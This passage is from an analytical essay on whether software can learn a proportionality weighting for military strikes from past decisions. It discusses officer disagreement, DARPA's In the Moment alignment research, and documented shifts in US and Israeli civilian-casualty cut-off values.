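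Judgments of proportionality differed more by political views than by any single fact. On average, hawks judged a plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, people in the centre 78.1 per cent, and doves 52.1 per cent. This is a correlation, and the researchers think a hypothetical exercise probably exaggerates it. A fuller legal test, which also covered whether the goal was worthy and whether a less harmful method was available, reduced approvals but did not narrow the political gap.

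Hawks and doves responded to the facts by similar amounts. If hawks simply gave civilian harm a lower weighting, moving the car out of the city should have mattered less to them. Instead, they seem to have started out readier to approve any plan. (The sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference in how they weighed the facts.)

A commander's general readiness to approve strikes would distort the fitted weighting. Suppose a hawk and a dove both have a weighting of 2, but the hawk adds 4 units to the value of every strike. For a strike with M = 6 and C = 5, both require a value of at least 10. The dove counts the value as 6 and refuses, while the hawk counts it as 10 and approves. An analyst using M − wC would conclude that the hawk's weighting is at most 1.2. The formula needs an extra constant for each commander, and estimating that constant requires strikes of different sizes.

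Newer work has found the same political divide among the general public. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*. In most of them, participants stated the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on a military headquarters. People on the right gave higher numbers than people on the left, even as neutral observers of a conflict between two fictional countries. In the last study, changing what participants believed about their political group's views did not change their own answers.

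### Noise and disagreement

Officers may give different answers because each is inconsistent from one day to the next, which is noise, or because they hold steady but different views, which is disagreement. Averaging affects noise and disagreement differently.

Suppose one officer's weighting varies from day to day around 1.75, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 25 independent days would typically be within about 0.1 of 1.75. It is a good estimate of the officer's usual weighting because the daily variations largely cancel.

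Suppose an army has two equal groups of officers. Everyone in the first group has a weighting of 1, everyone in the second has a weighting of 5, and nobody makes mistakes. The average is 3, which no officer holds. Adding more officers makes the estimate of 3 more precise without bringing it closer to anyone's view.

Even the average depends on how the analyst writes the formula. Kwik and colleagues use a limit, p, which is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify, or 1/w. The two groups have p = 1 and p = 0.2, which average 0.6 and give a weighting of about 1.67. Averaging their weightings directly gives 3. A strike with M = 4 and C = 2 passes at 1.67 and fails at 3, although both figures are averages of the same officers' views.

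The logistic model does not show the split between the two groups. In this example, ten officers from each group judge four strikes. The last column shows the model's predictions after fitting one weighting and one level of consistency to all 80 decisions.

| M | C | Officers with w = 1 | Officers with w = 5 | Approvals out of 20 | Model's chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 9% |
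| 4 | 2 | Approve | Refuse | 10 | 28% |
| 8 | 2 | Approve | Refuse | 10 | 72% |
| 11 | 2 | Approve | Approve | 20 | 91% |

The best fit is w = 3, with a consistency b of about 0.47. The model therefore describes 20 perfectly consistent officers as one erratic officer. If a developer then treats the disagreement as noise and applies 3 as a strict rule, the software will approve the third strike every time, against the settled view of half the officers.

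Asking every officer twice about the same strike would show whether they disagree consistently or answer at random, with even odds. About half would change their answers if they were answering at random, and none would if their views were consistent. The second question has to come late enough that they don't remember their first answer.

Some apparent noise may have a cause that the file leaves out. Roblyer (2009) designed experiments with officers and defence civilians on the theory that people weigh the same target and civilian casualties differently depending on whether they are winning or losing a war. If that is right, an officer's decisions could look erratic until the analyst sorted them by how the war was going.

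People can also share a bias, which averaging their judgments does not remove. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch) asked Americans whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State chemical weapons maker and one other person. When nothing was known about the other person, 58.5 per cent said yes, compared with 24.2 per cent when the person was an innocent farmer. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so many of these participants resolved the doubt in the wrong direction. Officers might do better than these laypeople, but surveying more people with the same bias would only measure it more precisely.

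### When a model beats the expert

The best argument for imitation comes from psychology. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test scores to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to predict that psychologist's judgments. The formulas usually predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly more accurately than the psychologists they imitated did.

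A judgment combines a person's usual way of weighing the evidence with noise from tiredness, distraction or the previous case. A formula fitted to the person's judgments keeps the first and drops the noise. If the noise has nothing to do with the right answer, dropping it makes the judgments more accurate. A model of a commander might apply the commander's weighting more faithfully than the commander does at the end of a night shift.

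In a 1979 paper, Robyn Dawes reviewed Goldberg's result and others like it. The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models of those judgments had 0.31. But formulas whose weights were random except for having the right sign reached 0.30, so the models' success is weak evidence that the experts had good weights. Knowing which scores pointed towards psychosis was nearly enough to rank the patients. Everyone already knows that more advantage counts in favour of a strike and more deaths count against it, including officers with weightings of 1 and 5. Those officers disagree only about the size of the weighting, which Dawes found made little difference when ranking patients.

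Goldberg could also check his formulas against diagnoses. Without them, he would have known that the formulas were more consistent than the psychologists, but not that they were more accurate. Judgments of excessive harm can't be checked this way, so a model's greater consistency doesn't show that it is more accurate than the commander. If the commander consistently undervalued civilian lives, the model would repeat that error in every case.

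An army would also be unable to tell whether the part of a commander's judgment that the model drops was noise. Suppose a commander refuses one in twenty of the strikes that the formula would approve. Some of those refusals may be lapses, and others may reflect something the commander noticed that the file has no field for. Goldberg could use diagnoses to show that the parts his formulas dropped did more harm than good on average, but an army has nothing comparable for checking its commander's refusals.

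Consistency still has some value on its own. Two villages in the same position should not get different protection because the commander reviewed the strikes at different times of day. A model of the commander's usual practice could catch such lapses. Goldberg's full argument also applies to the collateral damage estimate, which does have an outcome to check against.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

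In the Moment, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, builds algorithms that match the priorities of particular people. It is meant for decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) bases its test on one used in medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the boundary of an organ. Researchers in that field check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts have drawn.

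This test would need care when applied to strikes, because a weighting of 3 falls within the combined range of the two invented groups even though no officer in either group would recognise it as their own. The programme avoids part of this problem by matching algorithms to individuals as well as comparing them with a group.

DARPA's In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. DARPA assigned the algorithms to two companies, Kitware and Parallax, and the evaluation to a third, CACI (DARPA, 2023). Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The programme's central measure is an alignment score, which compares the algorithm's decision-making attributes with the person's.

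Researchers can give a language model such attributes without retraining it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) uses written instructions to tell the model which attribute to show. A model told to show low "protocol focus", for example, may break a rule when following it would give a worse result. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has a language model score the possible answers on several attributes, then picks an answer according to how close its scores are to a target profile. The scores need computing only once, so it is easy to switch from one person's profile to another's. One of the benchmarks allows 117,649 profiles. A targeting system built this way could switch from a weighting of 1 to a weighting of 5 just as easily, and the method would provide no basis for preferring either.

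In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes in 64 American military medical staff: how far each person favours patients who were not to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Participants then rated decisions by an AI matched to them, a baseline AI and a mismatched one.

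The matched AI was closer than the baseline to its human targets on all four attributes. When participants had to delegate to one of the two, they chose the matched AI 85 per cent of the time. Trust ratings also rose with alignment, but the correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal a preference that barely affects a rating.

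*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the AI agreed with a participant's own choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations helped mainly when the participant already agreed with the AI, so they seem to have reinforced trust more than they created it.

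Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes further trials in October 2025, in which British medics judged the decisions of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. DARPA had planned mass-casualty events for the programme's second phase, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes that phase as extending the work to cybersecurity.

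### From triage to targeting

An army could copy much of the experimental method by asking officers to judge the same difficult strikes, measuring how much their judgments differ, and having them compare recommendations without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them. This would show whether a fitted weighting represents any officer's judgment, which can't be learned from an archive that records only one commander's decision for each strike.

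However, an officer's trust in an algorithm is a poor measure of whether its weighting is right. Officers would probably delegate to an algorithm that has the same weighting as they do, whether that is 1 or 5, so an algorithm with either weighting would pass the test. An algorithm with a weighting of 0.1 would also pass if the army had an officer with that weighting. The civilians near the target would bear the consequences, but they have no part in the test.

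The triage attributes show how a trusted person's priorities can conflict with the law. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic who puts their own unit first may have a stable, measurable preference that a lawful system should leave out. The British trial covered unit loyalty only in choices between patients with comparable injuries, where medical urgency gives little guidance. A developer would still have to keep the preference from affecting other cases.

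*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* bases the decision to delegate on an agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and the range of actions open to it. An algorithm with exactly the commander's weighting could still approve the wrong strikes if it forecast half the true number of casualties.

Officers may also resist an algorithm when the expected harm is high. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, although explanations reduced this aversion. The bail judges Albright studied, by contrast, followed lenient recommendations in close cases. If the Israeli result holds in war, a learned weighting would have the least influence on the most harmful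 strikes, unless the designers added persuasive explanations.

### Choosing whose judgment to use

A designer who knows that officers disagree still has to choose what the software does. The main options produce these answers for the two invented groups on three strikes with two expected deaths each.

| Option | M = 4 | M = 8 | M = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander, w = 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
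| One commander, w = 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| National average, w = 3 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Most protective view, w = 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Referral when officers split | Refer | Refer | Approve |

Learning from one commander at least gives a weighting that somebody holds and can be asked to defend. This approach suits a tool that helps the same commander stay consistent. If the whole army uses the tool, though, how much protection civilians get depends on which commander's files the developers happened to choose.

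A national average depends on who is in the sample, even though it looks more representative. If 12 of 20 officers have a weighting of 1 and the other 8 have a weighting of 5, the average is 2.6. If the split is reversed, it is 3.4. If the majority's weighting were used instead, a change of only a few officers would move the result from 1 to 5. The sample's politics could also matter. At the approval rates in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a panel of 70 hawks and 30 doves would approve an average plan 79 per cent of the time, and a panel with the proportions reversed would approve it 64 per cent of the time. A government could reasonably adopt a national weighting as policy and take responsibility for it, but averaging officers' views doesn't make the result policy.

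Using the most protective commander's weighting has a legal advantage, since refusing a strike never breaches the proportionality rule. But it also lets one officer set the limit for everyone. An officer who would never accept a civilian death would stop every strike expected to cause one, including a strike on rockets about to be fired at a city. The designer could instead use a weighting that, say, nine in ten officers would consider strict enough, but would then have to justify ignoring the tenth.

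Referral keeps the disagreement visible, because the software would give an answer only when nearly all officers agree and would send the remaining strikes to a person, along with how the officers split and their reasons. A casualty cut-off, by contrast, would leave a strike with two expected deaths at a low level of command however much officers disagreed about it.

The panel has to be large enough to reveal disagreement. If one officer in ten would refuse a strike, a panel of ten has a 35 per cent chance of approving it unanimously, while a panel of 40 has about a 1.5 per cent chance. Unanimity can also reflect a shared bias, so a person should still check the strikes on which everyone agrees. The experts in De Wijze and colleagues' experiment converged so little that the software might refer most of the difficult strikes, which would save the staff little time.

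The person who receives the referral also has a weighting, so referral doesn't remove the arbitrariness. But that person can ask for more intelligence, look for a less harmful option and give reasons for the decision. Because the experts disagree, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would similarly focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) responds to the same findings with virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. An army that took this view would put more effort into choosing and training the officers who receive the referrals than into estimating their average weighting.

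## Past practice as the standard for future wars

Suppose an army has solved every problem discussed so far, so that its files are complete, its officers roughly agree, and its lawyers are willing to defend a weighting of 1.75. Its files still come from past wars, so using the weighting in the next one depends on premise 4, that a weighting learned from past strikes carries over to new situations.

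Past targeting decisions can be a poor standard for future wars for three reasons. New strikes may be unlike the old ones, which machine learning researchers call distribution shift. Governments or commanders may have since changed the standard. The standard used in the past decisions may also have been wrong when it was applied.

### Failures that look alike

Distribution shift can make a forecast wrong even if the weighting is sound. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in West Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, Defense Daily reports, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days.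 A model that copied the general's weighting perfectly would also have approved the strike, because it would have used the same forecast.

The weighting itself may also be wrong for a new war. Suppose the past decisions come from a war in which civilians could leave, so a commander who refused a strike could often try again a week later with fewer people nearby. In a besieged city, where nobody can leave, waiting no longer saves anyone, so a commander who cares about civilians just as much may approve strikes that the model would reject. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. This became a practical concern in March 2026, when Ukraine opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models.

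An official standard can also be mistaken. In 2016 the Pentagon revised its year-old Law of War Manual after critics called parts of it inaccurate or dangerous. Savage reports in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that the revision tightened the rules on firing at a target when human shields or weapons-factory workers are nearby. A model trained on legal advice given under the 2015 text would have learned the looser rule. An analyst would have to relabel the strikes covered by that advice, even if the war and the commanders had stayed the same.

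All of these failures look the same inside a headquarters, because commanders' decisions stop matching the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that commanders will refuse a strike with M = 6 and C = 5, but they begin to approve such strikes. If the scores omit something about the new targets, the staff should fix the scores. If commanders now accept more harm for the same gain, someone with authority has to decide whether the new tradeoff is lawful. If the old decisions were too strict, the army should retrain the model, but the new decisions could just as easily be wrong.

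### American cut-off values, 2001 to 2018

Armies don't publish their weightings, so casualty cut-off values are the best public record of how much civilian harm they have been willing to accept. But a cut-off value determines who approves a strike, so a change in it is only indirect evidence that the weighting has changed.

American commanders had no such cut-off before the attacks of September 2001, according to Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel who ran the Predator drone cell at the start of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar on 7 October 2001. A military lawyer forbade the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten said that a commander with a limit of six could then tell the lawyers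 to stand down if four people were near the target. This is one officer's memory, and he plainly resented the lawyers. But it suggests that the cut-off was first used to end arguments about whether to strike, although its defenders now value it for prompting that debate.

The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that it was 6 in later years and as low as 1 in Afghanistan, where Washington feared a backlash. By March 2015 it was zero for strikes on Islamic State. A Pentagon investigation used that figure when it found that a strike on a checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, had probably killed four civilians.

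BuzzFeed News cited reports that the value for Iraq had risen again, to 5, and in December 2016 the Associated Press put it at 10 for Iraq and Syria. The value for Afghanistan was still zero, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (2017). The article attributes the difference partly to Washington's relations with the Afghan government, which civilian deaths would have damaged, and partly to the greater threat from Islamic State. An analyst who pooled files from the two wars would therefore be averaging decisions made under two different foreign policies.

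Even when the limit was zero, strikes expected to kill civilians could still be approved. As a deputy commander in the later campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes wanted authority for a strike expected to kill 14 or 15 civilians. He would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, who agreed "100 times out of 100". A model that had learned the official limit would have classified these strikes as forbidden, while one trained on the approvals would have inferred that commanders were far more willing to accept civilian deaths than the policy suggested. The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018 because it considered them neither effective nor useful.

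### Gaza before and after 7 October 2023

A single Israeli order made the sharpest documented change in how many civilian deaths officers could risk. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack, the high command let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The order also let them attack the lowest-ranking fighters, including at home with their families.

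A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the high command removed that limit two days later. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 people. From November, the military halved the limit on civilians endangered by a strike on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

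Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. Before bombing his home in August 2014, officers telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, Israel gave no warning before an aircraft struck the house he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother.

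| Date | Place | Expected deaths allowed without higher approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Iraq | 30 | Defense Daily |
| After 2010 | Iraq | Reportedly 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| March 2015 | Iraq | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| December 2016 | Iraq and Syria | 10 | Los Angeles Times |
| Early 2017 | Afghanistan | 0 | Los Angeles Times |
| Before October 2023 | Gaza | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
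| 7 October 2023 | Gaza | 20 | Kingsley |
| From November 2023 | Gaza, low-ranking militants | Half the earlier limit | Kingsley |

The Israeli military disputes part of this history. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarised a report by the magazine +972, whose unnamed intelligence sources described a decision to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In response, the military told the Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment of advantage and expected harm for each target, and that officers don't make these assessments "categorically". It said it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive, and denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. When the Times presented its findings, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained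 that its methods had consistently followed the law, in a war "hardly comparable" to others.

The statement to the Guardian doesn't mention a number, and it is compatible with a limit of 20. An army can let its officers risk 20 civilians and still require them to judge every strike. Without the files, outsiders can't tell whether the officers did so. A ceiling is also a poor guide to the typical strike. The Los Angeles Times article multiplied the American limit of 10 by the 4,589 coalition strikes of 2016 to get 45,890 tolerated deaths, but Airwars's lowest estimate of actual deaths was 2,831. If the war in Gaza really was hardly comparable to others, the military could not have relied on a weighting learned from its earlier wars.

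The way officers estimated casualties changed along with the limits. In earlier campaigns, they commonly kept a building under extensive surveillance. In 2023 they often relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. The model assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the surrounding neighbourhood, although families in wartime often crowd together. Kingsley reports that senior American officers repeatedly warned Israel about the model's accuracy. C was therefore measured differently in 2014 and 2023, even where the recorded values are the same.

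### American policy since 2025

Since 2018 the United States has had no official number showing how far its standard has moved, but recent changes point towards looser rules. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed the limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones, widening the range of people commanders could target. In September he told generals that American forces don't fight with "stupid rules of engagement". ProPublica has also reported the end of the Pentagon's civilian protection mission.

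In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, issued a strategy for "military AI dominance". Seven weeks later the campaign against Iran began, and officials gave AI-enabled targeting much of the credit for its pace, according to Human Rights Watch.

Official definitions changed less. The Department of Defense report on civilian casualties in 2024 and the Department of War report for 2025 use the same test: whether it is more likely than not that civilian casualties occurred. Someone checking whether an old model was still valid could compare the two definitions and find no reason to change the model.

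### Advice from the wrong year

A hypothetical strike on a junior fighter at home has an advantage of M = 2 and 15 expected civilian deaths. If the files from before October 2023 gave a weighting of 1, the strike would need 15 units of advantage, and the model would advise against it. If officers then approved similar strikes with 20 expected deaths, those approvals would imply a weighting of at most 0.1. A model trained on them would require at most 1.5 units and would recommend the strike. By December the limit had fallen to 10 expected deaths, so an officer who followed that recommendation would have exceeded their authority.

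The weighting may never have changed. A senior officer told Kingsley that Israel's leaders believed they faced an existential threat. If that belief raised the value of each fighter from 2 units to 20, a weighting of 1 would have allowed 20 deaths. The decisions alone don't show whether the weighting fell or the military advantage rose. But the military tightened its rules in November amid a global outcry, which doesn't reduce the military value of a fighter, so at least part of the shift was probably a change in policy.

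### How a model could change the standard it learned

In these examples, the model became outdated as practice changed, but a model could also cause practice to change. Suppose an army gives every headquarters software with a weighting of 1.2, and a commander who would normally require 2 units per death considers a strike with a ratio of 1.5. The software marks the strike as proportionate. The commander can still refuse, but would have to explain a refusal and not an approval. After some years, most commanders approve such strikes. A lawyer who asks what a reasonable military commander would do then looks at what commanders do and finds that they approve at 1.5. This could happen even if nobody retrained the software on the new decisions.

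Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, makes a broader version of this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024). She argues that sensors, software, procedures and orders all shape a decision before the commander makes it. For example, a program may scan thousands of photographs and show analysts only the few it classes as containing a missile vehicle, which determines what they pay attention to. Lawyers usually treat reasonableness as a quality of the commander, who brings experience and good sense to the information available, but if Klonowska is right, an army has to design the whole system to produce reasonable decisions. She suggests, for instance, that software offering several courses of action encourages more reflection than software offering one.

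Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, starts from the problem that programs need thresholds, while the law uses vague terms such as "doubt", "feasible" and "excessive". An army might decide that 80 per cent certainty about a target leaves no doubt, or that a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of working isn't feasible. Vestner expects armies to apply these numbers to decisions made without AI as well, because one set of definitions is simpler to use than two. Allies would then share these definitions, and the law would become more definite. He doesn't think this must make targeting less humane, and he notes that states may resist to keep their freedom of action.

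Dorsey worries more about the effect on commanders. She sees decision-support software as an extension of the cut-off value. An early estimate can anchor a commander's judgment even after new information arrives. Commanders under time pressure may trust the output too readily, and those who follow it for years may lose the ability to assess proportionality without it. She also cites an ICRC warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would spread civilian deaths faster and more widely.

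The evidence for these arguments is uneven. Cut-off values and computerised casualty estimates have existed for years, and Gersten's account supports Dorsey's suspicion that a number can cut short a legal discussion. Klonowska can cite research showing that aerial images influence how commanders perceive a target. There is also experimental evidence that people defer to automated advice, though the deskilling study Dorsey cites concerns designers, not officers.

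The claim that software will change the legal standard is mostly a prediction. Vestner describes the change as "plausible" or "likely", and his clearest example for "excessive" is the Dutch weighting model, which needs someone else to supply the decisive number. He also assumes that an army must write down its thresholds, but a neural network can learn a threshold that nobody has stated. Klonowska's claim that algorithms are already reshaping reasonableness is a conceptual argument, and she cites no court that has judged a commander by a program's recommendation. An army could test part of the prediction by comparing approvals at headquarters that received the software early with approvals at those still waiting for it.

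Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, suggest that the law was open to this kind of change before AI arrived. They argue that proportionality has grown from room for discretion under particular rules into a "master norm" that remakes other rules "by stealth". Proportionality already works like a cost-benefit analysis, so software built on the same idea fits into it easily.

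### Human precedent

Defenders of a learned weighting can fairly reply that commanders also follow precedent. Officers learn what is acceptable from their predecessors, and a bad habit can spread through a headquarters without software. Keeping models out of targeting would not keep the standard stable, since the order of 7 October changed an entire air force's practice in an afternoon.

But people don't all follow a precedent in the same way. A dozen officers told Kingsley that some of their colleagues became less strict about protocol after the attack, while some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. If every headquarters had used the same model, such differences would have mattered less. A precedent also usually comes with some facts and reasons that an officer can use to argue that today's case is different, whereas the number 1.2 comes with none.

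### Retraining

Retraining often works well when a model is outdated because of distribution shift. If the staff adopts a new method of estimating casualties, for example, new decisions will show how commanders respond to it. But if the standard commanders apply has changed, retraining can turn a temporary lapse into the army's official advice.

The choice of years can determine the result. Suppose an archive has 400 decisions from before a war, which imply a weighting of 2, and 600 from its opening weeks, which imply 0.5. The average over all the decisions is 1.1. A strike with M = 8 and C = 6 fails at a weighting of 2 but passes at 1.1 and 0.5.

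Using every file gives more weight to periods of intense fighting, because armies make the most decisions then. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. Munitions aren't a count of decisions, but a model trained on the whole period would probably still learn mostly from those first weeks, when the rules were loosest.

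Developers will probably want the newest data, and a headquarters will want a model that agrees with its current decisions. Neither should decide alone which years of data to train on. A legal office outside the chain of command could require the developers to state whether they are correcting for new conditions, a deliberate change of policy or an old mistake. It could also run the old and new versions on the same fifty strikes and ask someone to justify each one that the old version rejected and the new version approved. Governments are least likely to welcome a refusal during a war, so the office would need enough independence to refuse a change even then.

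### A weighting that stays fixed

The best argument for a learned weighting may be that it doesn't change with people's emotions during a war. An army could set it in peacetime, when nobody is angry or afraid, and keep it when commanders are under pressure to accept more deaths. A weighting of 1 from before October 2023 would have flagged the hypothetical strike on the junior fighter on the first night.

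Strict limits have some support. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower cut-off values bring better outcomes for civilians, although the article doesn't give that evidence. But The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?* reports that an American military review of 2015 to 2017 concluded that delegating the authority to strike wasn't a major cause of the rise in civilian casualties. The review depended on the military's own counts, which missed many deaths, so it doesn't refute Woods.

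Strict limits can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected that the zero limit gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former military official told BuzzFeed News that once a president announces such a policy, militants will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. A weighting is less prone to these problems than a zero limit because it still allows a strike when the military advantage is large enough.

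A fixed weighting is also easy to get around. If the staff raise the score of a junior fighter from 2 to 20, a weighting of 1 allows ten times as many deaths without any change to the software. The army could fix the scores as well, but then the model would not reflect real changes in a target's importance. Leaders can also remove a safeguard, as Israel's did when they dropped the daily limit of 500 after two days. Fixing the weighting protects civilians only if the army does it when its standard is strict. A model frozen in October 2023 would have kept recommending the looser standard after commanders had tightened it.

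A one-way rule would keep some of the benefit. Commanders could refuse any strike, and the army could raise the weighting at once. But approving a strike below the peacetime weighting, or raising the standard score for a type of target, would require a senior officer's written reasons. Gersten's calls to Austin suggest that such referrals might stop very few strikes, but they would leave a dated, signed record each time the army accepted more civilian deaths for the same military gain.
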